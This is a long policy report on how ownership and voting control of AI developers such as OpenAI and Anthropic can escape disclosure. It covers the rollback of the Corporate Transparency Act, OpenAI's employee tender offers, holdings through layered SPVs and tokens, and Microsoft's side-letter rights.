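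The dispute over banks matters because bank records are the Treasury's main substitute for the register. Banks ask certain companies to name their beneficial owners, and law enforcement can obtain the answers in some circumstances. But GAO pointed out that banks ask when a company opens an account, not when someone creates the company, and that some transactions do not go through a bank or other institution with this duty. FinCEN also relaxed the duty in February 2026, so an institution no longer has to check the owners each time an existing customer opens another account, unless it has reason to doubt the earlier information or its own risk procedures call for a check.

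Another of GAO's objections to keeping only foreign companies on the register was that foreigners can generally own US companies without restriction. The Treasury regards foreign shell companies as a particular danger, but a foreign investor who sets up a Delaware LLC to buy shares in an AI developer does not have to report. One who uses a foreign company may have to, but only if that company registers to do business in a US state.

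The Treasury's argument is reasonable for a family restaurant or a small landlord, whose reports would have been a nuisance to file and would seldom have revealed anything, but it is much less persuasive for the laboratory in the table. A company with $1 billion can afford to list its officers and main owners, and it already needs lawyers to maintain its cap table. The same is true of most vehicles that hold large stakes in AI developers. Neither the Treasury nor GAO considered such companies separately, because both were concerned with financial crime.

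### The 2026 final rule and the deletion of records

FinCEN issued its final rule on 11 August 2026. The rule took effect on publication three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). It keeps the exemptions in the interim rule and adds some smaller ones. Foreign companies, for example, no longer have to identify the Americans who filed their registration papers.

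The Treasury now describes the original requirement as "in retrospect, an unnecessarily broad approach", according to *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* by the law firm Venable. The firm finds the word "permanent" curious, since the Act is still in force and a later administration could try to restore the reports.

The rule still matters for some offshore funds. A foreign pooled investment vehicle that is subject to the Act has to report at most one person, a non-American with substantial control, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. An offshore fund with an American manager might therefore report nobody. An offshore SPV that never registers to do business in a US state is outside the Act, as it was in 2022.

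Deleting the records already in the register may have a more lasting effect than changing the rule. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would delete information that US persons had previously reported. A future government can rewrite the rule, but if the deletion goes ahead, that government would have to collect the information again. It might never recover the names of people who owned a company in 2024 and have since sold their interests.

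### The court cases

Two groups of challengers had meanwhile asked the courts to strike down the Act itself. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld it on 16 December 2025, in a case brought by the National Small Business Association. The association petitioned the Supreme Court in April 2026, according to the court's docket in *National Small Business United v. Bessent* (2026). The challengers in the first Texas case, *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Blanche*, filed their own petition in May without waiting for the Fifth Circuit to decide their appeal.

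The government urged the Court not to hear the association's case. It argued that the final rule might have left the association with nothing to challenge (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). The association replied that a future administration could bring back domestic reporting (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear either case (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*).

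The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place without settling whether the Act is constitutional. If Congress wanted to require AI developers to report their owners, it could cite that decision, which upheld a far broader reporting duty.

The next challenge came from the opposite side. On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both the interim and final rules. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) lists their claims, including that FinCEN skipped required legal steps, gave no reasonable explanation and failed to consult the other two departments properly. It also reports that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the records by February 2027.

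The states sued in the federal district court in Oregon and asked it to stop FinCEN from deleting the records while the case continues, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that federal law requires FinCEN to keep the records. When they sued, it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting the records.

Much of the case concerns how far the Treasury's power to add exemptions extends. The Treasury can point out that the statute lets it exempt a "class of entities" and sets no limit on the size of the class. The states have a good answer, which is that the statute's definition of a reporting company has one part for US companies and another for foreign ones, and the rule leaves the first part with almost no effect. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to let the Treasury nullify half of its central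 definition. The Treasury's finding about usefulness is also harder to defend because of its own 2024 assessment.

If the states win, the laboratory, the founders' LLC and the SPV in the table could all have to report again, but the AI developer would not, because its exemption is in the statute.

### New York and the other states

New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act in 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act set up a database of LLC owners for use by government and law enforcement. State officials told GAO they wanted to identify problem landlords, tax evaders and employers who withhold wages.

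The New York law covers LLCs formed in the state or registered to do business there, but not corporations. It uses the federal definition of a reporting company, including later changes to the regulations. When FinCEN removed US companies from that definition, New York's law stopped covering them too. GAO concluded that the law currently applies only to LLCs formed under the laws of a foreign country and registered in New York. A founders' LLC formed in Delaware with an office in Manhattan therefore does not have to report under it.

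A few states require more. Alaska requires corporations to name anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of their shares, and Kansas has a similar rule for LLCs. Washington, D.C., requires companies to name anyone who owns more than 10 per cent of the company or has control over it. Delaware collects the name or address of at least one officer or director of a corporation, but not the members or managers of an LLC. A California bill to collect beneficial ownership information failed in 2024. Because the rules differ, a holding company can avoid most disclosure by forming in a state that requires little.

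### What the original Act would have shown about AI developers

If the 2022 rule had stayed in force, the register would have been most informative about young laboratories. FinCEN would have known the names of their senior officers and main owners, and would have learned within 30 days if a new person gained substantial control. That could have mattered for a company that raises large sums and builds powerful systems before it sells anything.

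For a large developer, the register would have helped only someone who already had the company's cap table. Suppose one person manages five SPVs that each hold 6 per cent of a developer's votes. The cap table lists five separate holders, but an investigator who looked up each SPV in the register would have found the same name every time, and could have worked out that one person directs 30 per cent of the votes.

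The investigator would have needed the cap table to know which SPVs to look up. A reporting company named its own owners but did not list its investments, so an SPV's report would not have mentioned the developer. The developer was exempt and filed no report naming the SPVs.

The register would also have missed many internal shifts in control at companies that did report. Suppose Marram Labs has no sales and has already named Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dana to FinCEN. Ben then signs the irrevocable proxy that gives Dana 79 per cent of the shareholder votes. He remains a beneficial owner because he is still chief executive, and Dana already was one because of her vetoes. No name or personal detail in the report has changed, so Marram does not have to file an update.

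## OpenAI's employee share sales, 2024 to 2026

Between late 2024 and August 2026, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $16 billion of their holdings in the company. OpenAI had no duty to announce the sales, and most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The holdings sold were a small part of the company, and ordinary shareholders do not choose its directors.

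### How an employee tender offer works

A company usually runs an employee tender offer in seven steps:

1. The board approves the sale and sets a limit on the total. Before its October 2025 sale, OpenAI raised the limit from $6 billion to $10.3 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025).
2. The company decides who may sell. OpenAI has required sellers to hold their stock for two years. It did not let its investors sell alongside staff in 2025, as Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported.
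3. The company and the buyers agree on a price, often the price of a recent funding round.
4. The company may cap the amount each person can sell, and it decides whose sales to reduce if staff offer more than the buyers want.
5. The company chooses or approves the buyers, using its power to restrict transfers. In the company agreement of Aestas, a vehicle for OpenAI equity, OpenAI (2023) prohibited any transfer that would force the vehicle to register its interests under the Securities Act.
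6. The company waives its right of first refusal, a contractual right to buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. Investors with a similar right must waive it too.
7. Staff decide how much to sell before the deadline, which must respect Regulation 14E's minimum period. At closing the buyers pay, and the company enters them on the cap table in place of the sellers.

The votes normally pass to the buyer with the shares. Options and restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, carry no votes until they become shares. Some private companies make staff sign a proxy that lets the chief executive or the board vote their shares. If the proxy ends on sale, the buyer gains the votes that management used to cast, unless the buyer has to sign a new proxy.

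When a company buys its own shares, Delaware law does not let it vote them, so every holder who did not sell ends up with a larger percentage of the votes. Suppose the staff of Marram Labs sell 200 of their 400 one-vote shares. If Ana, who has no votes, buys them, she holds 200 of 1,900 votes, or 10.5 per cent. If Marram buys them, only 1,700 votes remain, and Ben's percentage rises from 79 to 88 without his buying any shares.

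### SoftBank's purchase in late 2024

OpenAI held tender offers before SoftBank's. In an earlier sale reported by The Information, staff sold profit units (rights to part of future profits) at a valuation of roughly $27 billion. In February 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led a purchase at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

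In late 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. CNBC reported the offer in November. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) gave the detailed terms in December, citing one unnamed source.

OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff, and about 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock. If they offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees could still sell the full $10 million, but former employees could be sure of selling only $2 million. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so as much as $400 million might have found no buyer. The completed sale came to $1.5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

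Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a competitor, Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria for selling shares. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were selling.

### The October 2025 sale

Clark reported that by August 2025 SoftBank had bought another $1 billion of staff shares in a separate deal at a $300 billion valuation. On 2 October, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that staff had sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, Abu Dhabi's MGX and T. Rowe Price. The source was again unnamed. OpenAI, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price declined to comment, and MGX said only that it was pleased to be a partner and a significant investor.

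The number of sellers became public seven months later, in a *Wall Street Journal* report. More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached a new cap of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 therefore received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million. OpenAI had tripled the cap at investors' request. The old cap had also frustrated senior researchers who wanted to sell more, according to Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*.

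Staff sold only about two-thirds of the amount OpenAI had authorised. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) reports that people at the company read this as a sign of confidence. That is plausible, but the 75 people who sold up to the cap may have wanted to sell more.

Later accounts disagree about the valuation. HODL FM puts it at roughly $400 billion, and *OpenAI Employees Gain Substantial Wealth Through Recent Tender Offer* (Miller, 2026) puts it at about $150 billion. The correct figure is almost certainly $500 billion, which was reported at the time by Bloomberg (which supplied Ghaffary's report), Reuters (in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*) and AP News (in *OpenAI now worth $500 billion*, 2025). All three relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to the same person, but figures from OpenAI's restructuring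 later that month support them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, received a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a total of $500 billion. Miller also compares the price with an $86 billion valuation "from earlier that year", but that one dates from February 2024.

### The company as buyer in 2026

By August 2026 OpenAI had completed another employee share sale, of about $7 billion at an $852 billion valuation. This time OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. 金融界 notes that one unnamed person gave the amount and two identified the buyer. 赵 reports in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* that the money came from OpenAI's own balance sheet.

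OpenAI had plenty of cash because it had just raised $122 billion at the same valuation. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Investors bought new shares from OpenAI, which then used some of its cash to buy existing shares from staff. The effect is close to staff selling shares directly to investors.

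Industry statistics do not fill the gaps left by press reports. Carta, which manages cap tables for private companies, put share sales by private-company staff at about $1.7 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界. OpenAI's staff sold almost four times as much in October alone, so Carta's count evidently omits some of the largest sales.

SEC staff may know more than the public about who owns OpenAI. In June 2026, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock market listing, although it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. The ownership table in the filing will become public only if OpenAI goes ahead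 with the listing.

### How much of OpenAI changed hands

Dividing the amount sold by the valuation gives the approximate fraction of the company that moved each time.

| Sale completed | Reported buyers | Amount | Valuation | Fraction of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | 1.0% |
| By August 2025 | SoftBank | $1 billion | $300 billion | 0.3% |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and possibly others | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
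| By August 2026 | OpenAI | $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |

The four fractions add up to about 3.4 per cent, but the total is approximate because OpenAI was issuing new shares over the same period. The fractions measure economic stakes, not votes. In the March 2026 funding round, OpenAI sold about 14 per cent of the company, assuming the $852 billion valuation includes the new money.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that his stake was worth around $30 billion, or 3.5 per cent of the company at the 2026 valuation. That is about the total value of the shares sold in all these sales. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said that he owns no shares.

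### The Foundation's right to appoint the board

These sales matter little to formal control of OpenAI, which rests on the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Since 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). The Foundation holds a special class of shares in the company, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, reports that OpenAI made the same commitment to Delaware's attorney general.

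The Foundation must also approve a sale of the company, any new Class N shares and any new shares that carry a vote in the election of directors (with an exception for some Class B common stock). An investor could therefore buy every share the staff own and still have no right to appoint a director. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, still described the Foundation as having the power to appoint directors.

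Ordinary votes do matter for removing directors, because a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can dismiss one, as can the Foundation on its own, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The campaign worries that investors could use this power against directors they consider too attached to the charitable mission.

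They would find it difficult. After the restructuring the Foundation held 26 per cent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 per cent, according to The Decoder. If votes followed those stakes and the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90 per cent

of the remaining votes. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. The March 2026 round may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent, in which case the others would need about 86 per cent of the remaining votes. New share issues have therefore weakened the Foundation's protection more than the tender offers have.

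OpenAI's public charter shows how many shares it may issue but not who owns the company. It authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

A change in the Foundation's board would matter much more than any of these sales. At the restructuring, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members except for one person. Anyone who gained a majority on the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors without buying a share. The advance notices OpenAI must give California's attorney general do not expressly cover a change in that board's membership.

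### How tender offers could still affect control

There is good evidence that OpenAI uses its discretion over who may trade. It has set holding periods and caps, selected outside buyers and, in 2026, bought the shares itself. Its earlier rules made it harder for former employees to sell and penalised those who had joined competitors. After criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would participate equally. But current employees still had priority in SoftBank's offer six months later.

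This discretion lets management influence who becomes a shareholder and which staff can sell their shares. In a dispute over control, management could favour friendly buyers or delay a sale that would help its critics. The reported sales do not show OpenAI using its discretion to affect control, and the rules on former staff look more like an attempt to keep employees from leaving.

Repeated sales to the same investors are also well documented. SoftBank took part in three of the four sales in the table, and Thrive joined the October 2025 purchase after leading the one in February 2024. Any claim that either investor gained control this way is conjecture. SoftBank's two solo purchases amounted to about 1.3 per cent of OpenAI, while its $30 billion commitment in March 2026 was worth about 3.5 per cent. The public does not know how the October buyers divided their shares, but even a buyer that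 took all of them would have gained only another 1.3 per cent.

Merger law was unlikely to reveal such a build-up before the restructuring. OpenAI's for-profit business was then a limited liability company (LLC), and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires a buyer of LLC interests to give notice only if it gains a right to at least half of the company's profits, or of its assets on dissolution. Since the restructuring, purchases of OpenAI's voting shares have been subject to the Act's much lower threshold for corporations.

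There is little evidence that the sales moved votes from staff to investors. The 2024 and 2025 sales took place while the nonprofit still managed the LLC, and the units that staff had sold in the earlier $27 billion offer were essentially claims on profits. The October 2025 buyers presumably received shares in the new corporation a few weeks later, with any votes those shares carry. In the 2026 sale, nobody received the sellers' votes. Cancelling 0.8 per cent of the shares would raise a 10 per cent holding to only about 10.1 per cent.

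Proxy agreements could concentrate votes more quickly than these purchases. Buyers might have agreed to let OpenAI's management or a lead investor vote their shares, but no published account of the sales mentions this. Employees can also transfer shares outside a tender offer. According to Moneywise, some employees who reached the $30 million cap moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable investment accounts. The organisation that runs the fund then holds the shares.

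The effect of cash on employees' willingness to challenge management is the hardest to judge. Staff who have sold millions of dollars of shares can afford to resign or speak out, but those who still own shares may keep quiet to protect the price or their place in the next sale. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the terms after press reports and said it had never taken equity back.

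The clearest example of staff influence came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and most employees threatened to leave unless it reinstated him. The tender offer valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was pending, so employees had a financial reason to want the company to recover quickly. They may also have supported Altman or distrusted the board. Because staff were defending the chief executive against the directors, the episode does not show whether employees who have already sold shares are more willing to oppose management.

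## Stakes held through special purpose vehicles

OpenAI knows who the direct buyers are in its tender offers. Other investors can buy a claim on the shares from an existing holder, usually through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), and the company may never learn their names. Voting power can move in the same way, because an SPV's manager usually votes all of its shares.

### Four ways to buy exposure

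To set up a simple SPV, a manager forms a limited liability company (LLC), collects money from investors and buys shares from the developer or one of its shareholders. The investors own units in the LLC. After fees, they receive either part of the proceeds when the manager sells the shares, or the shares themselves after the developer goes public. They rarely have a say in how the LLC votes its shares. A lawyer for Tomales Bay Capital, a US firm whose funds bought SpaceX shares, told ProPublica that its investors were passive limited partners.

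A second SPV can buy units in the first. Managers layer vehicles this way when they cannot get onto a company's cap table themselves, according to Sydecar's *A Guide to Layered SPVs*. Brokers told Reuters that shares can pass through as many as five intermediaries, and in many deals an investor can see only the entity directly above (*SpaceX IPO leaves some private share buyers unsure what they own*, published by BNN Bloomberg in 2026). Some of the vehicles own only a right to buy shares later. The head of the brokerage Rainmaker Securities told Garfinkle (2026) that investors can also sell their units to one another, often without the company's approval (*As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning*).

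In a forward contract, an employee takes money now and promises to deliver shares later, typically once the company has listed. The employee stays on the cap table and keeps the vote, but the buyer gains or loses as the price moves. The employee may therefore vote on the company's future with little left at stake in it. A buyer who also wants the vote can ask for a proxy. Trade in future shares continued as Anthropic prepared to list. Lasmarias (2026) reported in *Anthropic Isn’t Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* that some investors were charging a fee for early access to shares they expected to receive.

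The fourth route is a token, a digital unit recorded on a blockchain, which a seller says will track the value of the shares. Staff at the SEC (2026) distinguish two models for tokens issued by outsiders. In the custodial model, someone holds shares and the token represents an indirect interest in them. In the synthetic model, the token is the seller's own product, and its value follows the share price. The staff assumed that the company did not restrict transfers, so their statement does not settle whether a token based on OpenAI or Anthropic shares is valid.

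| Route | On the cap table | Bears the gain or loss | Casts the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPV | The SPV | Its investors, after fees | Usually its manager |
| SPV that owns part of another SPV | The SPV nearest the company | The investors in both vehicles | Usually the manager of the SPV nearest the company |
| Forward contract | The employee | The buyer, if the employee delivers | The employee, unless he or she has signed a proxy |
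| Custodial token | The custodian, or an SPV | The token holder | The custodian or SPV manager, unless the terms pass the vote on |
| Synthetic token | Possibly nobody connected with the token | The token holder | The token carries no vote |

### A 10 per cent holding in two layers

Corrie AI, another invented developer, has 1,000,000 shares with one vote each. Three SPVs with three different managers appear on its cap table. A fund run by Elif owns 60 per cent of the units in each SPV, and the SPVs' operating agreements let whoever holds a majority of the units tell the manager how to vote.

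| Holder on Corrie's cap table | Shares | Share of votes | Elif's fund owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPV 1 | 40,000 | 4.0% | 60% of the units |
| SPV 2 | 35,000 | 3.5% | 60% of the units |
| SPV 3 | 25,000 | 2.5% | 60% of the units |
| Total | 100,000 | 10.0% | |

Corrie sees three unrelated shareholders, each below 5 per cent. Elif directs 10 per cent of the votes. Her fund's economic stake is smaller, because the other investors in the SPVs own 40 per cent of the units:

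0.60 × 10 per cent = 6 per cent.

Most of the fund's economic stake in Corrie belongs to its 400 investors. If Elif put up 2 per cent of the fund's money, her own economic stake in Corrie is 0.12 per cent. The other investors may each have put in a modest sum and have no interest in how Corrie is run, but their combined money gives Elif a tenth of the votes.

Elif does not have to report the holding under Section 13(d) because Corrie's shares are not registered with the SEC. She could also hand management of her fund to someone else. The fund would still own the same units and the SPVs the same shares, so neither Corrie's records nor the SPVs' would show that a different person controlled 10 per cent of the votes.

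A hidden block of this size would matter less at OpenAI or Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the directors. The block could still decide a close vote that needs a special majority. It would have no votes if the SPVs held non-voting shares.

### What court cases have revealed

The SEC and federal prosecutors have brought several cases over SPVs that offered stakes in private technology companies. The cases concern fees and honesty towards investors rather than voting rights, but the documents show how the vehicles work.

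The clearest case involving an AI developer is the SEC's complaint of August 2026 against Andrew Spaventa, whose 11 funds raised more than $74 million from over 800 people. One of the funds raised $5.8 million in 2024 for a stake in Anthropic. *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Spaventa's companies had acquired the position at $32.62 to $41.53 a share and charged the fund's investors $58.50. The SEC alleged that more than 90 per cent of the funds' holdings were stakes in other private funds, which claimed to hold the shares. Spaventa denies the allegations, and nobody has accused Anthropic of wrongdoing.

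Four days earlier, the SEC had announced a settlement with Adit Ventures Management over funds that bought SpaceX shares. Adit allegedly pledged its clients' fund assets as security for a $10 million credit line, according to *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market with Two Back-to-Back Actions* by Shulga, Bobrow and Wilson. If such a borrower defaults, the lender may gain a claim on stakes in a company that does not know about the loan. The Star's *SEC settles charges over SpaceX, Klarna, pre-IPO share fraud* (2026) reports that Adit and its chief executive settled without admitting or denying the allegations, though the chief executive publicly rejected them.

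The Justice Department's indictment *United States of America v. William Sarris* (2026) alleges that Linqto, the investment platform Sarris founded, created hundreds of SPVs for some popular companies. Linqto allegedly put no more than 99 customers in each SPV, to avoid a law that requires many funds with more than 100 investors to register, and created another when one was full. When one of those companies, which the indictment does not name, made a tender offer, Sarris allegedly sold it more than $18 million of shares, including some already allocated to customers, without telling those customers. Sarris's lawyer says he is innocent, according to InvestmentNews' *Executives of Linqto, bankrupt pre-IPO trading platform, face fraud charges*. If the allegation about the sale is true, Linqto's customers had no practical control over whether their shares were sold, and probably had no more control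 over how anyone voted them.

The fullest view of an SPV's investors came from a private dispute about Tomales Bay Capital. ProPublica persuaded the Delaware courts to unseal the firm's investor list in June 2026, the month SpaceX went public. The list revealed hundreds more names of investors with money in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia made investments of $800,000 to $40 million between 2018 and 2021. The firm's lawyer said that most, if not all, of the people on the list were not citizens of a foreign adversary, and that some did not live at the addresses given.

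Even this list did not always identify the people behind an investment. One entry is a Delaware LLC called HAL9001 Partners Fund I, which invested about $10 million and whose owners are still unknown. Tracing ownership through a vehicle to the people behind it, known as look-through, is difficult because each company's owner may be another company. Even large investors can struggle to get information about the vehicles they invest in directly. A fund that put $10 million into a SpaceX investment vehicle sued the vehicle in February 2026 for failing to deliver financial reports (Montgomery, 2026, *SpaceX Investing Co. Sued In Del. Over Unlaunched Reports*).

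### The size of the market

Garfinkle cites estimates of $62.5 billion to $120.9 billion for the US market in secondary sales of venture-backed companies' shares in 2025. They cover all industries and include sales that did not involve an SPV. Garfinkle reports only that a "substantial portion" goes through SPVs, and there appears to be no official figure for stakes in AI developers.

The wide range is unsurprising, since buyers and sellers rarely announce their deals. Hans Swildens, who ran the secondary investment firm Industry Ventures, estimated that only 10 per cent of transactions become public, according to Newsio's *Silicon Valley bubble risks heighten as investors pile into funds* (2025). Even a reliable total would not measure hidden voting power, because it would count the same shares each time they were sold and would include non-voting shares.

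### The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first public objection came after the trading platform Robinhood offered European customers "OpenAI tokens" in mid-2025. OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved any transfer, eWeek reported.

On 16 July OpenAI (2025) published a broader notice, stating that nobody may transfer its equity, "directly or indirectly", without its written consent and that any attempt to do so is void. The notice covers share sales, tokens, forward contracts and investments in SPVs that own shares. OpenAI added that unauthorised deals could invalidate the underlying equity, so an SPV might lose its shares because of its investors' deals. OpenAI also acknowledged that not every offer of exposure to its equity is a problem.

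Anthropic (2026) went further in a notice first published in February. Its bylaws void any transfer of its stock, or of "any interest" in it, that the board has not approved, and it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock. In May it named eight firms as unauthorised, including the trading platforms Forge Global and Hiive. Both replied that they handled only transfers the issuer had approved, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Anthropic has since cut the list to one firm, Unicorns Exchange, while cautioning that removal does not mean approval. In an earlier version of the notice, quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic also described anyone selling its shares to the general public as probably either "engaged in fraud" or offering something that might be worthless. It has since removed the reference to fraud.

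In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, a void share transfer is treated as though it never happened, as the lawyer Gabriel Shapiro explained in comments reported in Blockport's *Anthropic voids unauthorized secondary trades; Delaware test*. The buyer has no vote, and the company's books still show the seller as the owner. A voidable transfer, by contrast, stands until someone successfully challenges it.

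### Why transfer restrictions help only in part

This kind of transfer restriction binds the shareholder. An SPV that directly holds OpenAI shares cannot sell them without consent, but the SPV's investors are not OpenAI shareholders and may not have signed any agreement with the company.

Anthropic's phrase "any interest" in its stock is presumably meant to cover sales of units in an SPV. But under Delaware's LLC statute, a member has no interest in specific property that the LLC owns. An investor could therefore argue that selling units transfers an interest in the SPV, not in Anthropic's stock. OpenAI's threat to invalidate the SPV's own shares in OpenAI avoids that argument and gives managers a reason to watch their investors, but carrying it out would also hurt investors who had followed the rules.

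An employee who agrees to sell shares through a forward contract is a shareholder, so the restriction clearly applies, but the company receives no notice until the employee tries to deliver the shares. Axios describes similar agreements between SPVs and authorised holders as nearly impossible for companies to police. A synthetic token may involve no transfer for the company to void. Delaware law also provides that a restriction imposed after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if he or she accepts it.

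Companies can block an investor once they know about it. In 2021 Iqbaljit Kahlon, the manager of Tomales Bay, raised $50 million from Leo, a Chinese group, to buy SpaceX shares. ProPublica reports that SpaceX had the deal cancelled after the plan became public. Bloomberg Law's *Investor Battles Over SpaceX Stake in High Court* (2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief had made clear that the company would block any deal involving Leo. Kahlon then removed Leo from the fund. In June 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery largely upheld the removal. It found only that Kahlon had breached a duty of candour, and awarded nominal damages for the breach (Holland & Knight, 2025). Leo appealed.

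SpaceX did this without rewriting its bylaws, because a fund manager who wants more shares later has good reason to stay on good terms with the company. But SpaceX was acting on news that was already public. Testimony in the same case suggests that a company may not always want to know more about its investors. SpaceX's finance chief said he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese and Russian owners, among others, yet according to other testimony the company accepted Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or a similar jurisdiction.

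OpenAI promised to enforce its restrictions vigorously, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have asked a court to cancel an SPV's stake. Axios predicted in May that Anthropic would do little, because a legal fight over small investors could delay its listing.

### The case for SPVs

An SPV lets people invest in a private company when they could not meet its minimum purchase or get its attention on their own. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supports opening private markets to ordinary investors with suitable safeguards, and Cooley sees the recent prosecutions as part of that policy. The company also benefits because it has one line on its cap table instead of 50, as the finance newsletter OnlyCFO points out, and one signature to collect when it needs shareholders' consent. OnlyCFO considers many single-layer SPVs good for everyone involved but is suspicious of SPVs that invest through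 other SPVs.

In *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues that developers tolerated SPVs for years because thousands of investors counted as a few holders of record, which let the companies avoid public reporting. She says they objected only when they wanted to list. Her account of what the law rewards is persuasive, but her claim about when developers objected fits OpenAI less well. She dates OpenAI's notice to May 2026, but the company had published it ten months earlier, almost a year before it submitted draft listing papers.

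Mutual fund managers also vote shares on behalf of thousands of savers, but US mutual funds, unlike private SPVs, must publish their holdings and votes. If each SPV told the company who directs its votes, smaller investors could keep their access and the company could keep its cap table simple. Where SPVs are layered, the manager of the lowest one could say who directs its votes, but might have to rely on the next manager to say who controls the one above.

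## Side letters and partner rights: Microsoft and OpenAI before competition regulators

A contract can give a company a say in an AI developer's decisions even if the company controls no votes. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI are the best-documented example, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both examined them. Each inquiry took about a year or more, and both regulators redacted many of the terms from their published findings.

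### What the contracts can contain

A side letter usually accompanies an investment. A partnership agreement covers a wider relationship, such as the supply of computing power or a licence to use a developer's models, but it can include the same kinds of right. Marram Labs' agreement with Dana, who owns its data centres, could contain any of these terms:

| Term | What Dana would get |
|---|---|
| Information right | Monthly accounts and advance notice of new models |
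| Board observer | A representative who attends board meetings but cannot vote |
| Veto | The power to block a sale of Marram or an issue of new shares |
| Exclusivity | A promise that Marram will rent computing power only from her |
| Right of first negotiation | A period in which Marram must negotiate with her before approaching anyone else |
| Right of first refusal | The chance to take a deal on the terms an outsider has offered |
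| Voting promise | Ben's agreement to vote for a director she nominates |
| Conditional term | A right that begins or ends if something happens, such as a missed payment |

These terms are not securities, so a cap table omits them. Charter rights are attached to shares and pass to whoever buys them, while Dana's rights belong to her personally, and the contract binds only the people who signed it. Delaware companies must file their charters with the state, but not their contracts.

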